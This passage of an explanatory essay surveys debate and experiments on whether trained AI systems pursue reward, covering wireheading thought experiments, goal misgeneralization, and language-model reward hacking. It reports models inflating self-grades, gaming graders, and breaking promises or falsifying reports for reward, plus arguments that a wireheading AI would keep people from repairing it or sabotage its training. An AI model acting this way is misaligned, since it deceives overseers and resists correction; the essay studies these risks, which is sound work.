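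Turner and Pope developed these ideas into *shard theory*. It describes a learner's values as a collection of "shards", tendencies that past reward signals have strengthened and that particular situations activate. The man in the example might have one shard for pizza and another for his friends, and his choice depends on which shards are activated that evening and how strongly. This is a believable picture of people, who often want incompatible things. But the theory does little to predict which shards will form, so it is easier to apply to a person whose values we already know than to a new learner.

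### What Turner concedes

Turner's second claim, which people often confuse with the first, is that a reward function is not a measure of how good outcomes are, because its job is to shape the learner. In the original essay he concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". In a later version he says only that reward need not match what the trained system values, which is easier to defend.

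In September 2023 Turner added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods. A *policy* is a learner's rule for choosing actions, and these methods adjust it directly, making an action more likely when it brings more reward than usual. The methods themselves do not plan with a model of the world. Turner suspects that the main lessons also apply to learners that do plan, though he expects those learners to develop somewhat different values. People plan, so the restricted argument doesn't strictly cover the man eating pizza.

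Turner has also changed his mind about language models. He originally asked why a robot rewarded for putting trash away should start thinking about reward, any more than a robot that works in a blue room should start caring about blue walls. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before anyone trains it with reward. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood this in 2022, and that training on human ratings may well strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The second premise may therefore be false for language models.

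Turner concedes in a footnote that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry and needed the calories. If pleasure were the reward signal, most people would then be reward optimizers about pizza by his definition. He doesn't know how pleasure relates to the prediction error, but he doubts that they are the same. Experiments on liking support that doubt, because animals with almost no dopamine can still like food. The footnote is therefore evidence that people eat pizza partly for pleasure, but not that they eat it for the reward signal. People might also choose differently if asked about their friends instead of pizza.

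### The agent and the demon

Steven Byrnes defends a similar conclusion for learners that plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent that starts with no desires and a demon that edits the agent's desires. The demon can see the reward signal and how much the agent desired what just happened. If the agent felt 10 points of desire for something and the signal is −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon does not understand the world, so it follows a crude rule, such as changing the appeal of whatever the agent is thinking about.

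The agent and the demon together form a system that tends towards more reward. The agent alone plans for and pursues what it currently desires. In the prediction-error rule, the demon corresponds to the updating and the desires to the stored values.

Byrnes thinks that, roughly, people's goals are concepts in their learned model of the world. Someone can like football because they have a concept of football. They might enjoy a pattern of sounds they have never imagined, but they cannot want it or plan to bring it about. Likewise, to want the reward signal, a learner needs a concept of it, and that concept must gain value by being active when the signal arrives.

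Timing makes a learner less likely to value the reward signal itself. Byrnes describes walking down the street thinking about last night's television programme when someone punches him in the back. His attention moves to the pain almost at once, so his brain mostly connects the pain with the punch, not the programme. If credit goes mainly to whatever comes slightly before a signal, thoughts about the signal usually come too late to get credit. Sickness works on a longer timescale. Byrnes cites evidence that taste neurons remain in a special state for hours after they fire, which would let the brain connect nausea with a meal eaten much earlier.

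The brain also learns some associations more easily than others. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before illness, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with illness. Byrnes suspects that a similar bias favours simple sights and tastes over abstract ideas, which would make the idea of a neural signal harder to associate with reward.

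The order of learning matters too. A child learns that candy brings a reward signal. Years later, she learns that certain activity in her brain goes with the same signal. Because the candy already predicts the signal, no prediction error remains, and the idea of brain activity gains no value. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and compares it with blocking.

However, under this rule the candy keeps its value only if it predicts the signal perfectly. Suppose one piece in five is stale and produces no signal, so the value of candy settles around 0.8, and the child somehow notices the brain activity each time it occurs, just before the signal. A good piece then produces an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the idea of the brain activity gains part of that value. On later trials the idea keeps gaining value and the candy loses some with every stale piece, until the idea is worth 1 and the candy 0.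 In a January 2026 revision of his account, Byrnes also says that a better predictor will displace the one that came first.

A learner that could observe its own reward signal accurately might come to value that signal, since nothing else would predict it better. People can't observe their dopamine neurons, but they can feel pleasure, which may predict the signal more reliably than the look of a sweet does.

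### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, where a learner wants more of the reward signal if other things are equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, where it wants more no matter what it must give up. He very roughly equates a wireheading drive in people with the desire to feel good, so nearly everyone would have the weak drive and almost nobody would have the strong one.

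Byrnes expects the same of an AI system built like a brain. A learner that can think about itself will sometimes be thinking about the reward signal when it arrives, so preventing a weak drive for reward altogether would be difficult. He considers a strong drive trivial to avoid, because credit assignment only has to give some value, once, to anything other than the signal.

This argument shows that the learner will value other things besides the signal, but not that it will value them much. A learner that gives the signal 100 points and pizza 1 point values both, but would still act like a strong wireheader whenever it had to choose between them. The better reason to expect only a modest drive toward the signal is that many concepts share the credit over a lifetime, and most of them receive it before the learner has any idea of the signal. The strength of the drive depends on how the credit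 is divided, which nobody has measured. Byrnes himself warns that a learner with a weak drive might change itself into one with a strong drive.

### Wanting and liking in one circuit

In an appendix to his series on *valence*, Byrnes tries to fit wanting and liking into a single circuit. Valence, as he uses the word, is how strongly the brain endorses a thought, and it determines whether a person keeps the thought and acts on it. It is close to wanting, though it covers plans as well as cues. Liking is a separate signal, which comes from innate circuits. The brain combines it with a learned guess:

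valence = w × liking + (1 − w) × learned guess

The weight w changes with the situation. It is near 1 when water touches a thirsty person's tongue, so liking determines the valence and also trains the guess. It is near 0 when the same person is working on a maths problem, and each guess is then trained on the one that follows it, as in temporal-difference learning.

Byrnes uses this to explain wanting without liking. A cold person goes upstairs to fetch a sweater without enjoying the trip. Suppose liking is −2, the learned guess is 5 and w is 0.3. The valence is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 5 = 2.9, so the person goes.

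The circuit is consistent with rats liking sugar but not seeking it, provided that losing dopamine interferes with valence but not with the liking that feeds into it. Wyvell and Berridge's amphetamine results are harder to explain, because the formula has no term that lets a drug multiply the pull of a particular cue. Byrnes could add one, as Zhang and colleagues did. He calls the account tentative and gives about a 30 per cent chance that he will consider it importantly wrong within a year or two.

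One reader objected that innate circuits could never recognise an email from a close friend or the end of a research project, though both can be very pleasant. Byrnes replied that the innate circuits receive signals from learned predictors, so they can respond to thoughts as well as to food and pain. Someone lying in bed may realise that a colleague admires her, and that thought can be rewarding in much the same way as eating when hungry.

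Byrnes's circuit suggests why people can't wirehead for long by daydreaming, even if thoughts can trigger the reward signal. A person who keeps recalling a massage gets none of the pleasure of an actual massage, so the learned guess gradually falls and the memory becomes less appealing.

### Agents that work out where reward comes from

The strongest formal arguments that a learner will pursue reward concern agents that plan by expected reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses a thought experiment that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau published in 2011. They imagined giving an agent a *delusion box*, a device that lets it alter what it observes, including its reward, and concluded that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box to maximize its reward.

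By definition, their agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total of observed reward. Suppose honest work brings 0.6 units of reward per step and the box brings 1. Over 100 steps, the agent expects 60 units from work and 100 from the box, so it chooses the box.

Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rats that stimulated their own brains. The analogy holds for what the action does, but the learners come to the action differently. Olds's rats had to receive the current before they would work for it, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent can choose the box without ever having used it.

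Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a related argument in 2022 about an agent that is unsure what its reward depends on. In their example, a box displays a number that shows how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses. Its reward may depend on the number on the box, or on whatever number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is true by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera.

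Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly and has 1,000 steps left, and that the test costs it 2 units of reward. If the camera is what counts, the card will raise its reward to 1 per step, a gain of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. The test is worth making if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 2/400, or half a per cent. The camera hypothesis is true, so the test succeeds. The agent then has a reason to keep people away from the card, since anyone who removed it would cost the agent reward. (Byrnes agrees on this last point. He argues that a wireheading AI would be dangerous because it would expect people to shut it down and repair it.)

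The conclusion assumes that the agent plans sensibly under uncertainty and does not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent is trying to maximize expected reward. Turner grants that AIXI, an idealised agent that maximizes reward by planning over all computable hypotheses about its world, would kill everyone and then wirehead. But he denies that real training produces anything close to AIXI. The formal arguments therefore show what a competent reward-planner would do, but leave open whether training by reward produces one.

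In 2016, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed an agent that treats its reward as evidence about what is valuable and tries to bring about whatever the evidence supports. This is close to de Font-Reaulx's account of human value. But to remove the agent's incentive to wirehead, Everitt and Hutter still had to restrict which actions it could take, so treating reward as evidence does not solve the problem by itself.

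### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks that training pushes systems towards reward-seeking over time. In a comment on Turner's essay, he argues that a system that understands the world will score higher by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, and training favours whatever scores higher.

Turner had anticipated this argument. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet it produced people who care about food, sex and children and mostly don't think about their genes. Selecting for one thing also selects for everything that goes with it. If a learner gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object present, training favours seeking red objects just as much as seeking reward.

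This reply works as long as the red object and the reward always go together. Lukas Finnveden doubts that they do in practice. A system trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater, because raters make mistakes. Each mistake favours the reward-seeker, much as each stale piece of candy favoured the idea of brain activity. Byrnes responds that other features of training, such as a bias towards certain kinds of policy, might outweigh a small difference in score. They might, but the outcome would then depend on details that differ between training methods.

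Christiano also questions whether people are a good guide to what a reward-trained system will value. Human brains do much besides learning from reward, and he doubts that reward learning alone explains why people fear death or want their children to do well. If he is right, the fact that people care about more than reward is weak evidence that a system trained more completely by reward would too. Byrnes thinks innate signals, such as those for company and curiosity, can explain more of human motivation than Christiano allows.

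Leo Gao, also an alignment researcher, accepts Turner's main claim but not the reassurance that Turner draws from it. Gao argues that once a learner is part of the world it acts in, "reward" doesn't refer to a single thing it could care about. It could refer to a sensor, the program that calculates the reward, or the place in computer memory that stores the number, among other things, and each of these is an object in the world like pizza or trash. Some possible policies care about the number in memory and change it directly. No policy can score higher, so Gao expects a powerful enough training algorithm to find one of these.

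The relevant factor is how powerful the learning algorithm is, not how powerful the learner it trains is. Gao argues that people usually avoid wireheading because their reward circuitry is crude, and the rest of the brain can keep it from taking control by avoiding drugs and electrodes. On this view, people become addicted when they fail to foresee the consequences and the circuitry takes control of their behavior.

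One reader objected that training can strengthen only what a learner actually does, so a learner that never changes the number in memory is never rewarded for changing it. This protection weakens as training gets longer. If a learner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stumbling on the shortcut in each trial, the chance that it has still not found it is about 90 per cent after 100 trials (0.999¹⁰⁰) and below 1 per cent after 5,000. A learner that understood the shortcut and avoided it could reduce the risk much further. Gao replies that a stronger training algorithm might also use a model of the world to choose which policies to try, and so would not need to find the shortcut by accident.

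### A network that follows the reward

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, rejects Turner's claim more completely. He says it applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners, and that people and language models do pursue reward. He also denies that the claim is reliable even for the model-free methods Turner limited it to.

His example is a choice between two levers, of which only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained with a model-free method learns to choose left. If the experimenter then moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left until it has been retrained for a long time. This is the kind of learner Turner describes. Now suppose the network has a memory and receives a record of its past rewards, and that the reward often moves between the levers during training. After training, this network may choose the wrong lever about five times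 when the reward moves, then switch to the correct one.

Simple arithmetic shows how it could do this. Suppose the good lever pays 60 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the odds that they have swapped start at 1 to 30. The lever that was good will fail 80 per cent of the time if they have swapped and 40 per cent if they have not, so each failure doubles the odds. After five failures in a row the odds are 32 to 30, and the other lever is now more likely to pay.

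A training method that does no planning has thus produced a network that works out where the reward is and goes there. Gwern compares this with evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who can. Conversely, a planner can turn its conclusions into habits that need little computation and no longer take account of reward. We therefore can't tell what a learner will pursue from its training method alone.

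Gwern's example undermines Turner's restriction, but it doesn't show that the network values the reward *signal*. During the test, the network's connections are fixed, so the reward no longer trains it. The network responds to a number among its inputs, which makes the number a learned object. "Pursuing reward" can therefore mean pursuing the record of a signal that no longer trains the network. This may not be reassuring, because a network that pursues such a number might tamper with it if it could.

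### What brains add to the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the learner has a concept of the signal. Turner's man at the pizza shop was not thinking about a reward signal, while a language model has been trained on text about reward and Gwern's network receives a record of it. Millard's results with rats suggest that an ordinary dopamine signal can teach an animal about food without becoming an outcome the animal has in mind, but that an unnaturally strong signal can become one. People do have a concept of pleasure, and they feel it while they eat, so they can easily come to value it. But because liking and the dopamine signal are separate, people's desire to feel good isn't strictly a desire for the signal. An AI system that sees its reward as a number would be observing the signal itself.

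What a learner pursues may also depend on whether it has tried the shortcut. Byrnes imagines an agent that receives reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. It will come to want the button pressed, but it need not want to break open the wall and short the wire behind it. If it did so once, its values would change and it would want to do it again. Rossi's mice fit this pattern, since they worked for the laser after experiencing it. People who feel no craving for drugs they have never taken fit it too.

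A critic of Byrnes thinks this is too fragile. A stupid agent would be happy with a video of the button, a smarter one would want the real button pressed, and one smarter still would turn to the wire. The critic sees no reason for the agent's desires to stop at the button. Byrnes answers that a video brings no reward, so it soon loses its appeal. Shorting the wire would bring reward, but until the agent has done it, the wire has no value to the agent and so doesn't attract it.

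The salt experiment is a partial exception, because the rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted strong salt while needing it. But they already knew the taste, and it is hard to see what innate circuit could give a new value to a reward signal the animal had never experienced.

Ring and Orseau's agent would not need to try the box, because it plans by expected reward. Byrnes denies that brains plan this way. A person can believe that an action would bring a huge reward and still find the thought of it unappealing, because learned values determine how good a plan seems and do not automatically change to match the belief. People who know how heroin feels to others but do not crave it are better evidence for Byrnes than Balleine's rats, which did not yet know that the sugar water had become disgusting.

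The neuroscientist Seth Herd thinks that people do plan by expected reward but are bad at it. In his view, someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine vividly pictures her family's distress and gives it more weight than the many pleasures she would have inside. A more capable planner would add up the rewards more accurately and might get in. Herd has to treat her concern for her family as a miscalculation, but she could reply that her family's distress is what she is trying to avoid. The amphetamine results are also hard for Herd to explain, unless the drug raised how much reward the rats expected.

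Finally, a learner's present values might lead it to avoid a shortcut to reward. Turner argues that a clever robot which cares about putting trash away would realise that pressing its reward button could make it care about the button instead. It would then no longer put the trash away, so it leaves the button alone. He thinks this is why most people don't wirehead. Byrnes says that he wouldn't mind if his favourite ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children.

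Jacob Cannell replies that a learner clever enough to predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and should pursue it. Turner answers that people noticed how one indulgence leads to another long before anyone knew about reward circuits. They could foresee the change and dislike it without treating reward as their goal. His answer shows that a learner can avoid a reward to keep from being changed by it, but only if it already values something else more. Byrnes points out that the same motive could make an AI system resist its trainers, because it would have a strong reason to sabotage the process that edits its desires.

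No rat has shown this kind of foresight about an electrode, and in people it seems to work best before the first use. Portenoy's patient understood very well what her electrode was doing to her, but by then she had been using it for a long time. Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an AI system until the system can predict what pressing it would do, for the same reason that parents keep cocaine away from babies.

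## What trained AI systems turn out to pursue

The choice test is much easier to run on artificial learners than on animals, because researchers write the reward themselves. They can separate the reward from the things that usually come with it and see which the learner pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

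Counting coins alone would have hidden this, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent.

The agent gave up both the coin and the reward for something that had always accompanied them, which is roughly what one would expect from Turner's argument. But it saw only the screen image and had no record of its reward, so it could hardly have pursued reward itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a learner would do if it could pursue reward itself.

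The network had one part that chose actions and another, the value function, that predicted how much reward was coming. The value function had learned to assign high value to a particular place, while the part that chose actions had learned to move in a particular direction. Even in this simple agent, the value function was not a reliable guide to what the agent pursued.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. An agent that ignored the coin but still hit it in half of those levels would lose only 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent of the reward. The result supports Finnveden's view that small differences in score can determine what a learner comes to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect when the coin could lie anywhere in the last fifth of the level.

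However, a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some support to Byrnes's reply to Finnveden, that other features of training can outweigh a small difference in score. They trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although this was no longer a perfect way to find the cheese.

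In another of their games, an agent got reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward. Like the Brelands' raccoon with its coins, the agent had learned to pursue something that was only a means to reward.

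A mistake in the reward can also make an agent hoard keys. Suppose a chest is worth 20 points and takes about 100 steps to reach, and the designers also give 1 point for every step spent holding a key. Opening chests then earns roughly 0.2 points a step, while standing still with a key earns 1. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that even a slight error of this kind can make the worst possible behaviour the most rewarding. Hoarding looks the same from the outside in both cases, but only in this one does it maximize the agent's reward.

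### Three kinds of reward hacking

People use "reward hacking" for several behaviours that give different evidence about what a learner pursues. A cleaning robot, for example, might get its reward from a camera that checks for dust.

- **Exploiting a flawed task:** the robot sweeps the dust under the rug. It can learn this by trial and error without knowing that there is a camera.
- **Aiming at the grader:** the robot works out what the camera checks and cleans only that. If it came to believe that the camera checked something else, it would change what it cleaned.
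- **Seizing the reward channel:** the robot interferes with the camera or its readings, which is wireheading.

The coin agent did none of these, since its reward was correct and it simply got less of it.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on small games that researchers had designed for safety experiments. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers really want. The prompt showed a model the board and its possible moves but did not explain the goal.

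In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one rewarded square instead of going round the track. This exploited a flaw in the task but earned only about 9 points of visible reward, while another model that completed laps earned 24. GPT-5-mini seems to have got stuck on a small reward instead of finding the largest one. Some failures in this game also came from not knowing the task. When the researchers told a third model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45.

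One game tests whether a model will seize its reward channel. The task is to water tomatoes, but one square makes every tomato look watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points of visible reward but only 3.4 on the hidden score. We can't tell from the scores alone whether it meant to fool its own sensors. In another game, a model got an excellent hidden score for not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook the square that shut it down for an object to collect.

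Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible reward. This widened the gap between the two scores, because the models settled on a strategy that earned reward early and stopped exploring. More reward training does not automatically correct a learner that started out pursuing the wrong object.

### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a model direct control of its reward. Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and summarised news stories in one sentence. In one condition, an outside score set the reward. In a second, the model also graded its own work, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

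When Llama's own grade set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while their quality stayed at about 0.05. When an outside score set the reward, both were around 0.20. Across the experiment, self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and 0.55 when they didn't. The difference of 0.37 is the better estimate of how much control over the reward inflated the grades. Even the 0.55 gap may overstate the models' overconfidence, because the quality score measures overlap with a reference summary, and good summaries usually score well below 1.

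The models controlled the reward channel because the experimenters had let them set their own reward. They didn't need to want reward to learn to give themselves high grades. Suppose recent rewards have averaged 0.6 and the model gives itself 0.9. The training method strengthens whatever the model just wrote, including the high grade, in proportion to the difference of 0.3. If the model had given itself 0.4, the method would have weakened that grade. High grades would therefore become more common even if the model had no representation of what they were for.

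Rats that press frantically for a laser pose the same difficulty. To find out whether the model had made reward its goal, the experimenters could have told it after training that only accurate grades would now earn reward, then tested it before rewarding it again. A model pursuing reward should have changed its grades at once, whereas one with a strengthened habit of writing high numbers should have kept writing them.

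### A hint about reward against an instruction

Researchers have run a test of this kind on o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. They tested copies saved early and late in a stretch of reward training meant to improve its abilities, before the model had any safety training.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which a model is instructed to give one kind of number but gets a hint that another kind will earn the reward. The late copy followed the hint more often than either the early copy or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when told in the instructions that this would be misaligned or would lead people to review its reasoning.

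The late copy was aiming at the grader, but its motive is unclear. One commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would have avoided such obvious misbehaviour, so this one probably wanted the reward itself. The post's author replied that the copy had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect consequences for misbehaviour. A model that sought reward only as a means to something else might have acted the same way.

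*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the reasoning it writes before answering, o3 also increasingly discussed how someone might be scoring or monitoring it. In one test it wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation". Yet successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training, so a model can think a great deal about its grader without cheating.

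Safety training had uneven effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 55 to 3 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95 to under 1 per cent. In a test with an impossible programming task, the reasoning fell only from 62 to 58 per cent. OpenAI says that where the reasoning disappeared, the model may have started behaving well for good reasons or may just have stopped writing its reasons down.

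Such passages are also hard to interpret. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes OpenAI's reading of the published transcripts. A better test would be to change what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, uses a method that resembles outcome devaluation in rats. Instead of changing the value of a food, it changes the model's belief about the grader.

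The researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, without giving any reward. One copy's documents said that the automatic grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, while another copy's said the reverse. The documents never described how an AI system behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

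The two parties had to disagree because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred that others shared it, so a model that used single quotation marks might have been trying to please users. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might have recognised the test.

They repeated the comparison with other features of code, and with users and an invented European law in place of the leadership. They tested o3 at four points in its training. On average across 14 programming tests, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and the results were mixed in the other two.

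In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needs to finish its task. Some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that the leadership wanted honesty, and others said the reverse.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
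|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded honesty produced most of the change. The model with that belief also believed that the leadership preferred a finished task, but it mostly kept its promise anyway. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the difference was again small for the early copy and large for the late copy.

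To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can modify, to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the aims of the first and third, but in three of the four tests the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its aim poorly. They may be right, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result. Such a bias would not easily explain why the same documents had a larger effect on o3 later in its training.

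Still, this is one training run of one model, and the copies had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its own models, Claude Fable 5, has an internal representation of its grader. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

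### What cheating teaches

A model that learns one way to cheat might have learned only a narrow trick, or it might have become more interested in its grader generally. Højmark and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Those versions had learned to pass the tests without solving the problems, which by itself shows only that they exploited a flawed task.

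The documents about style didn't mention cheating, but they affected the cheating models more. For one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from another company. The effect may be smaller in Kimi partly because the documents were written about OpenAI. At least for gpt-oss-120b, learning to exploit flawed tasks seems to have made it try to satisfy graders more generally.

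As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) found that training on open reward hacking made models behave worse in situations unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable can reduce this effect, though not reliably. This bears on the argument about credit assignment, because the rewarded action is the same with or without the permission. What the model learns from the reward apparently depends on how it understands the action, which is close to what Turner and Byrnes say about thoughts.

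OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on the copy of o3 from late in training and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because that copy had rarely hacked its rewards successfully. Greater attention to a grader and generally bad behaviour are probably separate effects of training.

### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

A language model has read about rewards and graders before anyone rewards it, unlike Schultz's monkeys, which did not know they had dopamine neurons. This weakens Byrnes's "finders keepers" argument, because the model's concept of reward can receive credit from the start.

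Language models that read about a grader's preferences changed what they did, even with no reward. People don't start to crave heroin by reading about it, but someone who already craves it will act on news of a new dealer, and the models' response seems closer to that. The documents told the models how to please a grader, and they affected the late copy of o3 much more than the early one, which had seen the same kind of documents. Reward training had apparently given the late copy more reason to use the information.

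During the tests, these models acted on a belief about a grader's verdict. Nobody was training them on reward at the time, so they were not pursuing the reward signal that changes a learner. The verdict is a learned object, like the light that rats pressed a lever to see. The models resemble Gwern's network, which followed a number that no longer trained it. Turner can therefore be right that learners come to value things that went with reward, while a model still does whatever it thinks will score well.

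Language models contain something that resembles the brain's value signals. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that they could use under 1 per cent of a model's artificial neurons to predict, with moderate accuracy, whether it would answer a question correctly. They call another small group "dopamine neurons" because these neurons become more active when the model makes unexpected progress and less active when its reasoning goes wrong.

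Switching off the top 1 per cent of the value neurons in a single layer cut one model's score on a set of maths problems from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons barely changed the score. In the one layer where the researchers compared different kinds of task, factual recall held up much better than reasoning. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply have unusually strong activity.

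Xu and colleagues' "dopamine neurons" are less like the brain's than the name suggests. In the brain, dopamine changes what an animal learns, and stimulating dopamine neurons can make a mouse press a lever for hours. The model's neurons track how well an answer is going, but they don't change its connections while it answers questions, and nobody has shown that a model will work to activate them.

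Liking is the hardest part to compare, and none of these experiments measured anything like it. Berridge could read a rat's liking from its face. A language model can say that it enjoyed a task, but it learned to talk about enjoyment from people, and its developers may have rewarded some ways of talking about it over others. Without an independent measure, we can't tell from a model's hard work for a high grade whether anything in it corresponds to enjoying the grade.
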